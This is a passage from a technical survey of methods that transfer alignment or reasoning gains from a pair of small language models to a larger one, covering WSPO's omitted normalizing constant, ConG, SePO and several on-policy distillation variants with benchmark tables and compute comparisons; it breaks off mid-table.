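DPO learns from comparing answers, so it needs two for each prompt. Comparing the small model before and after alignment gives a reward for any text, so one answer is enough and nobody has to judge it. The answer can also be bad, because if alignment made it less likely in the small model, its target is negative and the strong model learns to avoid it.

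Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, use a squared loss of the same kind, with ratings in place of the shift. They wanted to train on data such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are far more plentiful than paid comparisons. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, give a second argument for training on single answers. When both answers in a pair are better than what the model would write, a preference loss still raises the probability of one relative to the other, and can lower the probability of one or both. A loss with a separate target for each answer can raise both.

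That advantage depends on the targets being right in absolute terms, and here the derivation of WSPO has a gap.

### The missing constant

The exact optimum for an implicit reward includes division by a normalizing constant, Z. In logarithms, with Δ_strong now the shift at the optimum,

γ · Δ_strong(y) = Δ_small(y) − γ · log Z

The WSPO loss leaves out the last term. In the earlier example with three possible answers and γ = 1, the loss is zero on all three only if the trained model's probabilities equal the products of the strong model's starting probabilities and the small pair's ratios, which are 0.12, 0.5 and 0.5. No model can reach these values because they add up to 1.12 rather than 1. This sum is Z, so the exact optimum misses the WSPO target for each answer by log Z, or about 0.113.

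The table shows what the training target would be in this example if all three answers were one token long and each answer in the dataset appeared equally often.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model at the start | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| WSPO targets (sum 1.12) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact optimum | 0.107 | 0.446 | 0.446 |
| Lowest WSPO loss, data with A, B and C | 0.116 | 0.442 | 0.442 |
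| Lowest WSPO loss, data with A and C only | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

With all three answers in the data, the result is very close to the exact optimum. The last row is more like real training, where a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give. The loss can then reach zero, but the whole error falls on B. B drops from 0.50 to 0.38 and ends up below C, although the two should tie.

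Omitting Z makes the outcome depend on which answers are in the dataset. If Z is above one, every target for that prompt is too high, and training favours the listed answers over all the others, a little like ordinary fine-tuning on them. If Z is below one, training makes the listed answers too unlikely.

Zhu and colleagues argue in an appendix that the constant is close to one. It is exactly one if γ is 1 and the strong model starts out identical to the unaligned small model, because the products are then the aligned small model's probabilities. It can move away from one as these two models differ more, and a small γ can move it much further. With γ = 0.5, the three products add up to 1.80, and C alone would need a probability of 1.25.

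For long answers, how much the error matters depends on the size of the answer's shift. Suppose log Z is 3 and γ is 0.5, so every target for the prompt is off by 1.5. That error hardly matters for an answer with a shift of +30, but it is larger than a shift of +1.

Richemond and colleagues treat the term as necessary. They train a second network to predict a separate constant for each prompt, and prove that the correct model and the correct constants together are the only solution, provided the data cover every answer the reference model could give. They also point out that removing the constant biases the gradient when the answers come from a fixed dataset. If the model in training wrote the answers itself, the constant's effect would average out to zero. In their experiments with a 770-million-parameter T5 model, sharing one value across a batch lowered the win rate against the starting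 model from 76.6% to 72.1%. The drop is moderate, and their rewards were ratings, whose constants may vary more than those of a small pair.

Z is usually impractical to estimate directly because it is an average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's answers, and a few rare answers with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that, if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples. They instead replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original rewards were, so Z has a known value, β · (exp(1/β) − 1). A developer could do the same with a small pair's shifts by having the strong model write several answers to each prompt before training. This would discard the sizes of the shifts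 and keep only their order.

Datasets with two answers per prompt allow a repair that takes less compute. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) fits the difference between the rewards of two answers, so the constant cancels. Applied to a small pair, the loss would compare Δ_small(y₁) − Δ_small(y₂) with γ times the same difference for the strong model. In the example, C's shift minus A's is 1.83 for both the small pair and the strong model at its exact optimum. Nobody would have to say which answer is better. But the developer couldn't divide each shift by its answer's length before subtracting, because the constant would no longer cancel between answers of different lengths.

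WSPO's results show that a method can leave out the constant and still produce large gains. How much better it would do with the constant is unknown, but testing this would take fairly little compute.

### Results with Qwen2 and Llama models

Zhu and colleagues started with a toy task in which the reward depended on the length of the answer. This is useful for checking the mechanics, since counting tokens measures the transfer, but length is also about the easiest thing for a shift to convey. They then moved on to dialogue, followed by general instruction following.

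The main experiments used a pair of Qwen2-1.5B models to train Qwen2-7B. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model compares each answer with one from a fixed GPT-4 model, and the score is the percentage of the tested model's answers that win.

| Strong model | Before training | DPO on the strong model | WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
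| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 39.70 | 39.30 | 49.60 |
| Qwen2-7B base | 5.30 | 10.70 | 29.00 |

With 500 prompts, chance can move a score near 50 by about four points either way, so both gains are too large to be noise. A pair of 0.5B models, a third of the size, still brought the instruct model to 45.00, which kept about half of the gain. The difference between 45.00 and 49.60 is close to the margin of error, however.

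They also tried the shift from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, which gave Arena-Hard scores of only 7.70 to 9.30. This is surprising, because instruction tuning teaches a base model to follow instructions, which is what it lacks. One possible reason is that instruction tuning combines several training stages with different aims and changes the model a lot, so the shift mixes many changes and the small model's probabilities may be unreliable on much of the text. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when they extrapolated weights. The preference stage alone seems to give a cleaner signal.

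### How much of the gain is amplification

Zhu and colleagues describe an amplification effect: the strong model ends up better aligned than the small model it learned from. The method partly explains this, because γ can be below 1 and the strong model starts from a higher level. Their more interesting claim is that WSPO works better than aligning the strong model directly, which depends on the comparison with DPO.

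That comparison seems to overstate WSPO's advantage. DPO barely changed the instruct model's score (39.30 against 39.70), while the DPO runs in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) raised the Arena-Hard score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 33.8 to 44.3 and that of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct from 20.2 to 29.3. Those gains are about as large as WSPO's. There, each model trained on its own answers, which a separate reward model had ranked. Zhu and colleagues tried a range of DPO settings, so careless tuning probably doesn't explain their weaker DPO result, but the choice of answers might. The models also differ, and a newer small model may have had more room to improve.

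The base model's DPO score of 10.70 is an even weaker baseline. Developers normally apply DPO only after supervised fine-tuning, because a model that doesn't yet answer questions gains little from training on fine distinctions between answers. A developer deciding between WSPO and direct alignment would want results for the 7B model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and a comparison of the total compute with that of aligning the small model and transferring the shift.

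The plain Arena-Hard score also doesn't correct for the judge's preference for long answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the correction for length, the WSPO-trained instruct model won 47.04% of comparisons, so long answers can't account for all of its quality. But this result is also a reason for caution about what such judges measure. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is ten times as large, had a win rate of 34.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 in the search experiments of Zhou and colleagues, and it is hard to believe that the 7B model was more capable. Preference training teaches a style of answering that language-model judges rate highly, and a small pair of models is well suited to passing on that style.

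Zhu and colleagues also ran the transfer from a 1B to an 8B Llama model, so the evidence covers more than one model family. They did not test whether the strong model refuses harmful requests or resists attempts to get around its training. The evidence so far is that WSPO makes chatbots' answers more popular with judges, and any broader claim is an extrapolation.

### A rerun that lowered the strong models

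The 2025 paper on contrastive weak-to-strong generalization also ran WSPO, as a baseline for its own method, but found that it made the strong models worse. The paper used pairs of 3B models that had gone through DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Arena-Hard scores fell from 40.1 to 33.7 for the Qwen model and from 25.2 to 16.9 for the Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K and on an easy set of science questions fell by two to three percentage points.

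The paper's version of WSPO is not a strict replication, because it trains on answers written by the small model instead of the usual answers from an outside dataset. The change was meant to make every method learn only from the small model, but the paper acknowledges that this lowers WSPO's performance.

The result is still informative, because the loss is the same and only the answers differ. The source of the answers should matter a lot because it affects the sign of their average shift. Answers sampled from the aligned small model have a positive shift on average, because alignment made them more likely, or zero if alignment changed nothing. Answers sampled from the earlier checkpoint have a negative shift on average. So if all the answers come from one of the two checkpoints, most of the targets may have the same sign, and the strong model mainly learns to write more like the small model,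 or less like it. The differences between shifts contain the information about which answers are better, and a loss without a constant for each prompt does not separate those differences from the shift that the answers share.

A developer can check for this before training by looking at the distribution of shifts in the dataset. If nearly all have the same sign, it would be wise to add answers from other sources or use the version of the loss that compares two answers to the same prompt. Answers from several models of different quality are probably the safest choice, though Zhu and colleagues' results and this rerun cover only two cases from what must be a wide range.

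### Having the small pair write the answers

Contrastive weak-to-strong generalization, or ConG, uses the shift to produce the training answers in the first place. The small pair writes an answer to each prompt one token at a time, always choosing the token with the highest value of

log(aligned probability) − (1 − α) · log(earlier probability)

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 this is ordinary generation from the aligned small model. With α = 0 only the shift counts, and the small pair would often choose very improbable tokens that happen to have large shifts. To prevent this, the method only considers tokens that the aligned model finds at least a tenth as likely as its top choice. The experiments used values of 0.4 and 0.5.

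The strong model is then fine-tuned on the small pair's answers. Next, it writes its own answer to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the small pair's answer over its own. The table gives win rates in percent, with the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures corrected for length.

| Training of the strong model | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | Llama3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama3-8B, Arena-Hard |
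|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 25.2 |
| WSPO on the small model's answers | 18.6 | 33.7 | 17.3 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the aligned model's ordinary answers | 33.0 | 40.7 | 28.7 | 25.9 |
| Fine-tuning on answers written with the shift | 38.7 | 57.8 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 43.0 | 61.2 | 38.3 | 43.3 |

The most useful comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Copying the aligned small model's ordinary answers gave almost no gain, while copying answers that exaggerated its alignment gave a large one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the final score of 61.2 is well above the aligned 3B model's 44.3.

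Some of the improvement comes from the length and style of the answers. On AlpacaEval, the Qwen model's raw win rate rose by 21.7 points, but correcting for length cuts the gain by about half, to 10.7 points. Arena-Hard's style correction reduces the Qwen model's gain from 21.1 to 16.2 points and leaves the Llama model's almost unchanged. The published examples are consistent with this. When asked what Kevlar consists of, the original Qwen model gave a short answer that named the wrong chemical, while the trained model answered correctly and also covered manufacturing and uses.

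The methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 was the judge and when human raters judged a tenth of the evaluation. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed, and by no more than one point for the fully trained models. This makes the method safer than the WSPO rerun. Training the Qwen model also took less compute, 13.8 GPU-hours against 17.0, though this excludes the time the small pair spent writing the answers. The method's weakness is that the strong model learns from text a 3B model wrote. This is acceptable for everyday questions, but on a problem the small model can't solve, the answer will be wrong however well it reflects the alignment.

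### Selecting the tokens that matter

A small pair can also help when a developer already has good preference data for the strong model. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (SePO), Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the shift only to choose which tokens the strong model should learn from. They had GPT-4 assign rewards to individual tokens in 1,000 examples, and in one of the datasets, about a third of the tokens in the preferred answers held 80% of the reward.

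They therefore aligned a small model with DPO and computed the shift of every token in the preference data. They kept the 30% of tokens with the highest shifts in each preferred answer and the 30% with the lowest shifts in each rejected answer. They then trained the strong model to make the first group more likely than the second, ignoring all other tokens.

With a 1.1B pair, SePO raised the Arena-Hard score of LLaMA2-Chat-13B from 12.0 to 15.5, compared with 13.5 for ordinary DPO and 14.7 for the best of the other methods. These margins are small. SePO's lead over DPO was larger on a lower-quality preference dataset, where DPO reduced the 13B model's score to 10.6 and SePO raised it to 13.6. Leaving out most of the tokens seems to keep a strong model from learning the faults of answers worse than its own.

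These experiments also give some idea of how good a small model has to be. For Pythia-6.9B, a 410M model raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.0% to 13%, slightly above DPO's result. A 1.4B model added almost two more points, but a 70M model reached only about 5.7%. The smallest models assigned similar shifts to most tokens, so the shifts barely distinguished the tokens that mattered from the rest.

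The amount of preference data used to align the small model also mattered, especially for larger strong models. LLaMA2-Chat-7B ended up worse than before training if the small model had seen less than about half of the data, and the 13B version did if it had seen less than about 70%. Using less data to align the small model can therefore do more harm than good, and this risk is greater when the strong model is already good.

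SePO beat all the other methods in only 40% of comparisons in mathematics and programming, compared with 70% in writing, role-play and question answering. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model needs to train on a whole chain of reasoning and learns less from isolated tokens. Token selection may therefore work less well for reasoning models, which have been the focus of most recent work on transfer. A later method, *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training* (2025), scores tokens by the difference between the model in training and a reference model, so it doesn't need a separate pair of small models.

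SePO avoids training on uninformative tokens but still needs preference labels. A developer without labels could have a small model judge which of two answers is better, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) does, but that signal depends on the small model's judgement rather than on how alignment changed its probabilities. A developer with only a small pair and some prompts can choose between WSPO on a varied set of existing answers and ConG on answers the pair writes. ConG has stronger evidence for chat, including human ratings and checks on length and style. WSPO is the better candidate when there are good answers available that the small model could not have written, provided the shifts in the dataset don't all go in the same direction.

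## Training on the strong model's own outputs

A fixed set of answers can only correct mistakes that appear in it. If a strong model often drops a minus sign when it expands brackets, but no answer in the dataset contains that mistake, WSPO never computes a shift for it and the model keeps making it. One wrong token can also lead the model into text unlike its training data, where further errors are more likely, a problem known as exposure bias. Training also changes what the model writes while the dataset stays the same, so the dataset becomes less representative of the model's outputs with every update.

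The 2026 methods have the strong model answer prompts throughout training and use the pair of small models to score its answers. This requires the slow generation that WSPO avoids, but the scores apply to outputs the strong model currently produces.

### Copying, split into three parts

These methods all modify on-policy distillation (OPD), in which a model writes text and learns to copy a teacher on that text. The signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the trained model's. Training makes the token more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if it is negative, until the two models agree.

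Even a much better teacher doesn't guarantee success. With larger teachers, *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) found that 200 updates closed only 13.0% to 47.5% of the accuracy gap. The teacher also has to be reliable on text it did not write. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) describes a model for images and text whose teacher often failed to finish its solutions. OPD passed this fault on to the model and erased the progress it had made through fine-tuning in finishing its answers. Fixed answers have an advantage here because a developer can throw out the unfinished ones.

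With a small teacher, the OPD signal also contains the mismatch between the two starting models. Fu and colleagues separate it out by splitting the signal into three parts. In the formula, each name stands for the probability that the model gives to one token:

log( small after / strong now ) = log( small after / small before ) − log( strong now / strong at start ) + log( small before / strong at start )

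The first part is the small pair's shift from reward training. The second is the strong model's change so far, which is subtracted so that the push weakens as the model moves. The third is the mismatch.

The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows the effect if each answer is a single token. At the start of training, the strong model has not changed, so the second part is zero.

| | A | B | C |
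|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair's shift | −0.92 | 0 | +0.92 |
| Mismatch between the starting models | +0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| OPD signal | −0.41 | −0.51 | +0.92 |

The mismatch cancels more than half of the push against A, so copying pushes B down harder than A.

Heo and colleagues wrote a wrong answer claiming that water turns to steam when its temperature drops from 5°C to −5°C, and scored it with a Qwen3-1.7B student and a 4B teacher. The copying signal for "into steam" was positive, while the teacher's shift from its own base model was negative. They attribute such cases to the student giving the wrong words an even lower probability than the teacher does, which makes the copying signal positive even though the teacher also gives them a low probability.

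Proxy OPD drops the mismatch and multiplies the strong model's own change by a strength coefficient λ:

signal = small pair's shift − λ · strong model's own change

This signal is zero, up to a constant shared by all candidate tokens, when the strong model's change equals the shift divided by λ. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* shows that ordinary OPD is the special case where λ is 1 and the strong model's own starting checkpoint replaces the earlier small checkpoint.

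To test whether the shift is a more accurate signal than copying, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B directly by reinforcement learning and used the resulting shift as the standard. On 2,048 answers written by the original 8B model, they compared this standard with the shift of a 1.7B pair and with the copying signal from the trained model in that pair. The median correlation across tokens was 0.64 for the shift and 0.47 for copying. When they compared only how the tokens ranked, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.29. The small pair's shift thus seems to identify the largest changes fairly well, but the many small ones much less well.

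### Direct-OPD step by step

Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, applies the same idea in a short loop:

1. Have the strong model write several answers to each problem in a batch. The default is four answers of at most 2,048 tokens to each of 64 problems.
2. At every position in an answer, list the 16 next tokens that the strong model considers most likely.
3. Run both small checkpoints on the same text and compute the shift of each listed token.
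4. Multiply each shift by the strong model's probability for that token, after rescaling the 16 probabilities to add up to one. Treat the product as a fixed number.
5. Update the strong model to make tokens with positive products more likely and tokens with negative products less likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting checkpoint.
6. Repeat with fresh answers, for 300 steps by default.

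In symbols, if p(v) is the rescaled probability of token v and r(v) its shift, each position contributes this to the gradient:

Σ p(v) · r(v) · ∇ log q(v) − α · (gradient of the KL penalty)

Here q(v) is the strong model's probability before rescaling, and α is the strength coefficient. Feng and colleagues either fix α or adjust it by a simple rule during training.

Weighting the shifts of all 16 candidate tokens by their probabilities gives the average result of sampling the token many times. This removes much of the noise in a simpler algorithm that uses only the shift of the token the strong model sampled.

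Suppose only three candidate tokens matter at some position, and their average shift is 0.06. If we ignore the KL penalty, the update changes each token's raw score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its shift and that average.

| Candidate | Strong model's probability | Shift | Push on its raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.156 |
| But | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.012 |
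| Wait | 0.1 | +1.5 | +0.144 |

Adding 5 to all three shifts would leave the pushes unchanged, because the average would also rise by 5. The missing constant that distorts WSPO therefore has almost no effect here, as long as the listed candidates hold nearly all the probability. The weighting also reduces the effect of enormous shifts on tokens the strong model would almost never write.

Direct-OPD credits each token only with its own shift and ignores the token's effect on later text. In the earlier example where starting with X usually led to an error, it would teach the strong model to avoid the error after X but would not directly teach it to avoid X. In exchange, the signal is much less noisy than a sum over thousands of later tokens.

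Feng and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero when they trained their own small models, as did Fu and colleagues, so the case for these pairs rests on the results rather than the theory.

### Results when the strong model starts ahead

Feng and colleagues' main pair consists of R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning. Training raised its accuracy from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024 and from 24.0% to 37.5% on AIME 2025. In a second pair, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 61.8% for Nemotron-1.5B to 72.5% for QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

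| Strong model | Small pair | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | JustRL | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | JustRL | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | JustRL | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | QuestA | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B | QuestA | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

The Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B results with the JustRL pair are the most informative, because those models already beat the trained small model. The shift raised R1-Distill-7B to 63.1%, whereas ordinary OPD had lowered it to about 50%. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a five-point gain equals about one and a half problems. Still, all ten comparisons went in the same direction.

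The Qwen3-1.7B rows are less of a test of weak-to-strong transfer, because that model is barely larger than its teachers and its starting score was below both teachers' scores after their own training. It's more interesting that it finished seven points above JustRL-1.5B, which it could hardly have done by copying.

### Proxy OPD in three subjects

Fu and colleagues tested Proxy OPD in mathematics, code and instruction following. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.7B and a 4B Qwen3 model separately in each subject, then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting shifts. They chose λ on mathematics (1.5 for the 1.7B pair and 1.0 for the 4B pair) and kept these values for the other subjects. The table gives average scores in percent.

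| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before and after its own training | 8.5 → 25.5 | 12.1 → 29.0 | 21.7 → 46.3 |
| 4B, before and after its own training | 16.0 → 46.5 | 21.0 → 29.9 | 29.4 → 56.1 |
| 8B at the start | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 8B, copying the trained 1.7B | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| 8B, using the 1.7B shift | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 8B, copying the trained 4B | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
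| 8B, using the 4B shift | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |

The shift beat copying in five of the six comparisons. The exception was instruction following with the 1.7B pair. This exception matters because instruction following is the closest of the three subjects to alignment in the usual sense.

A small model's improvement from training predicted the strong model's gain better than the small model's final performance did. In code, both trained small models scored about the same, but the 1.7B model had improved almost twice as much as the 4B model. The 1.7B model's shift raised the 8B model by 15.1 points, compared with 11.2 for the 4B model's shift.

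Part of Proxy OPD's advantage comes from λ rather than from removing the mismatch. When Fu and colleagues used the same λ of 1.5 with ordinary copying, the 8B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 41.0% to 46.2%. Replacing the copying signal with the shift raised it further, to 50.8%. Holding the strong model closer to its starting point therefore accounts for about half of the improvement over ordinary copying on this test, and for more than half on AIME 2025.

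Fu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models without thinking mode, in which the models write out long reasoning before they answer. This helps explain the low starting scores. In Heo and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on AIME 2024 in thinking mode, without any of this training. With the 4B shift, it reached 62.5% without thinking mode. Much of the gain may come from restoring a way of reasoning that the 8B model already had, which is easier than teaching it something new.

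Fu and colleagues also transferred the 4B pair's shift indirectly. They trained the 1.7B model on it, then used the resulting change in the 1.7B model to train the 8B model. The 8B model averaged 43.9% in mathematics, below the 47.5% from direct transfer from the 4B pair but well above the 36.6% from the 1.7B model's own reinforcement learning.

### Building a teacher from three models

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces W2S-OPD, which keeps OPD's objective but changes the teacher. The new teacher is a frozen copy of the strong model with the small pair's shift added, the same correction that a developer can apply during generation. The strong model trains on its own answers to match this teacher, so that it no longer needs the correction. In theory, Proxy OPD has the same target.

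The experiments used three kinds of pair. The first is a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning. The second is two untrained models, one 4B and one 0.6B. The third uses the same 4B model twice, once with a hint towards the correct solution and once with a hint towards a wrong one. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-8B, again without thinking mode, on four mathematics and three programming tests.

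| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| Copying the trained 4B model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| W2S-OPD, reinforcement learning pair | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| W2S-OPD, pair of different sizes | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| W2S-OPD, pair with different hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The trained 4B model itself scored 48.8% in mathematics and 61.5% in code, so the 8B model overtook it only in mathematics.

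Yu and colleagues present the size pair as a success because both of its models are weaker than the 8B model and neither needed any training. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* calls transfer from such pairs weak or unreliable. The results conflict less than these descriptions suggest, since Yu and colleagues' size pair raised mathematics scores by 6.0 points, while their reinforcement learning pair raised them by 34.8. A size pair takes almost no effort to try but is a poor substitute for a trained pair.

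The hint pair is weaker still, and it needs a known solution to every problem. Yu and colleagues looked at the 1% of tokens with the highest shifts in 200 solutions. With the hint pair, 16.4% of those tokens stated the final answer, compared with 3.8% of all tokens, so some of the hint pair's signal just points to the answer. The reinforcement learning pair put more weight on tokens that analyse the problem or plan the solution, and less on tokens that carry out calculations.

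Training with W2S-OPD only on mathematics also raised the 8B model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 38.9% to 56.5%. Copying raised it almost as much, to 54.4%. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, W2S-OPD raised the score from 26.3% to 27.0%, and copying lowered it to 25.9%. The IFBench differences are too small to show that the shift protects other abilities, though there is no sign of damage either.

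The same experiments cast doubt on how much it matters whether the strong model writes its own training text. Fine-tuning on fixed answers and ordinary OPD gave similar results, and only the new teacher brought a larger improvement. The main comparisons in these papers don't include one strong model trained twice on the same shift, once on fixed answers and once on its own. Such an experiment would show how much of the progress since WSPO comes from on-policy training and how much from better pairs.

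### Learning from a larger model's change

On-Policy Delta Distillation (OPD²), by Heo and colleagues, uses the same kind of shift for the opposite purpose, to train models smaller than the teacher. For example, it trains Qwen3-8B with a 30B teacher. The shift also covers more, since it includes all the training between the teacher's base model and its finished reasoning version.

OPD² gives a signal only for the token that the student wrote. It subtracts the average shift of the likely alternatives from that token's shift, then compares the result with the ordinary copying signal. If the two have opposite signs, the update ignores the token. This check replaces the KL penalty. With neither the check nor the penalty, the reward would keep favouring the token with the highest shift until that token had all the probability. Training stops when the student matches the teacher, because the copying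 signal disappears. This makes sense when the teacher is better, but it would hold back a student that is already ahead.

The table shows average scores in percent. "Exaggerated copying" is an earlier method that multiplies part of the teacher's signal to push the student beyond the teacher.

| Student and subject | Before | Copying | Exaggerated copying | OPD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without thinking, mathematics | 46.9 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 71.6 |
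| Qwen3-8B without thinking, code | 25.1 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, mathematics | 73.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-8B thinking, code | 50.8 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B, mathematics | 60.6 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 67.8 |
| Gemma4-E4B, code | 55.2 | 36.9 | 45.1 | 49.5 |

The thinking-mode rows are a harder test because the student is already good. Copying lowered its mathematics score, while OPD² raised it by 2.2 points. For Gemma4-E4B, every method lowered the programming score, though the drop was smaller with OPD². Science scores rose by 1.6 to 8.1 points in all three cases.

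In tests with Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the shift with the copying signal lowered the mathematics score by 4.1 points with thinking mode off and 5.3 points with it on. Leaving out the sign check or the subtraction of the average raised or lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. The benefit therefore comes almost entirely from the shift, which supports the central idea of transfer. But the teachers were larger than Qwen3-1.7B, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a small model's shift can help a stronger one.

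### The methods under the same conditions

*Waypoint-OPD*, a comparison by a separate group, used one pair of 4B models to train three larger Qwen3 models without thinking mode. The 30B-A3B model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The trained 4B model averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics tests and 55.4% on five programming measures.

| Strong model | Subject | Before | Copying | OPD² | Direct-OPD |
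|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Mathematics | 26.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| 14B | Mathematics | 27.3 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 57.6 |
| 30B-A3B | Mathematics | 28.0 | 51.2 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| 8B | Code | 41.0 | 43.9 | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| 14B | Code | 47.7 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| 30B-A3B | Code | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

Direct-OPD beat copying in all six cases, but in mathematics its lead was only 1.4 to 4.7 points, while copying alone raised scores by more than 23 points. These larger models started far behind the trained 4B model, so they could improve a lot just by copying it. Removing the mismatch matters more when the strong model starts ahead, as R1-Distill-7B did. The sign check in OPD² probably hurt its results because it ties the method to the teacher, which is small here.

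The paper's own method filters the shift using a third checkpoint from the middle of the small model's training, and it had the best average in all six cases. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) also improved on Direct-OPD in most settings by keeping only a tenth of the positions. Direct-OPD did better than copying, but in a later comparison by Park and colleagues it did far worse than a method that also uses a verifier, so it may not be the best choice when a verifier is available.

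### Combining several shifts

A developer may want to pass on several changes, perhaps from small models that specialize in different subjects. In W2S-OPD's formula, the shifts simply add up, so the target is proportional to

strong model's starting probability × (ratio of pair 1)^a × (ratio of pair 2)^b

where the developer chooses a and b. The order of the pairs makes no difference to this target, whereas training on one after another can overwrite what the model learned first. But if two pairs push the same token in opposite directions, their shifts cancel.

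Yu and colleagues avoid such conflicts by using the mathematics pair only for mathematics problems and the code pair only for programming. A single 8B model trained this way scored 52.1% in mathematics and 61.1% in code, about the same as training on one subject at a time (51.8% and 60.9%). This shows that one model can learn both changes, but the experiment didn't test whether adding two shifts at the same token works.

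Feng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-1.7B on the JustRL shift and then on the QuestA shift, and concluded that the gains can accumulate. Both shifts come from training on mathematics, so this is closer to a second round of the same training than to combining different skills.

Fu and colleagues found a conflict when they added a third subject. They trained one 8B model on the shifts of three 1.7B pairs, with each batch drawn from a single subject.

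| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy OPD, each subject separately | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Proxy OPD, all three together | 37.8 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Copying, each subject separately | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| Copying, all three together | 28.7 | 33.0 | 36.2 |

Mathematics and code improved slightly, but instruction following fell 6.3 points, almost half its gain from separate training. The loss was larger still with copying, so the conflict is not specific to the shift.

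To look for a cause, Fu and colleagues gave the three trained small models the same text and compared their predictions. The mathematics and code models agreed on 94% of tokens, but the instruction-following model agreed with each of them on only about 78%. This lower agreement fits the results, though three models are too few to establish it as the cause. A developer who combines a reasoning shift with one for helpfulness or refusals should measure each behaviour separately, because an average over all three subjects would partly hide a loss like this one.

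### The cost compared with direct reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues' transfer to R1-Distill-7B also beat direct reinforcement learning on AIME 2025 when the small model and the 7B model trained for the same number of steps. Training for 1,500 steps on 32 A100 GPUs took about 160 hours for the small model and about 320 hours for the 7B model. The transfer added only 4 hours on 8 GPUs. In a second test, training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps and transferring the result to Qwen3-4B matched direct training of the 4B model, at 63.5% on AIME 2025.

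They suggest that reinforcement learning is more stable and easier in a small model. Fu and colleagues' results are less favourable. In their training curves, training the 8B model directly for 400 steps beat transfer from a small model trained for 500. The 4B model needed 1,200 steps before its shift did slightly better. In the final scores, the directly trained 8B model was ahead of the 500-step transfer on both AIME tests but behind on two other competitions. Whether training a small model produces an equally good direction in the same number of steps probably depends on the models and the training recipe.

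Fu and colleagues' small model also took almost as long to train as the large one. On the same eight A100 GPUs, one step took 23.2 minutes for the 4B model and 24.8 for the 8B model. The transfer took about 25 hours, or 15% of the 165 hours for direct training, but it can't start until the small model pair exists. The table gives total hours for training one, two or four 8B models, based on their measured times and assuming that every transfer takes equally long.

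| Method | One model | Two models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning on each | 165 | 331 | 662 |
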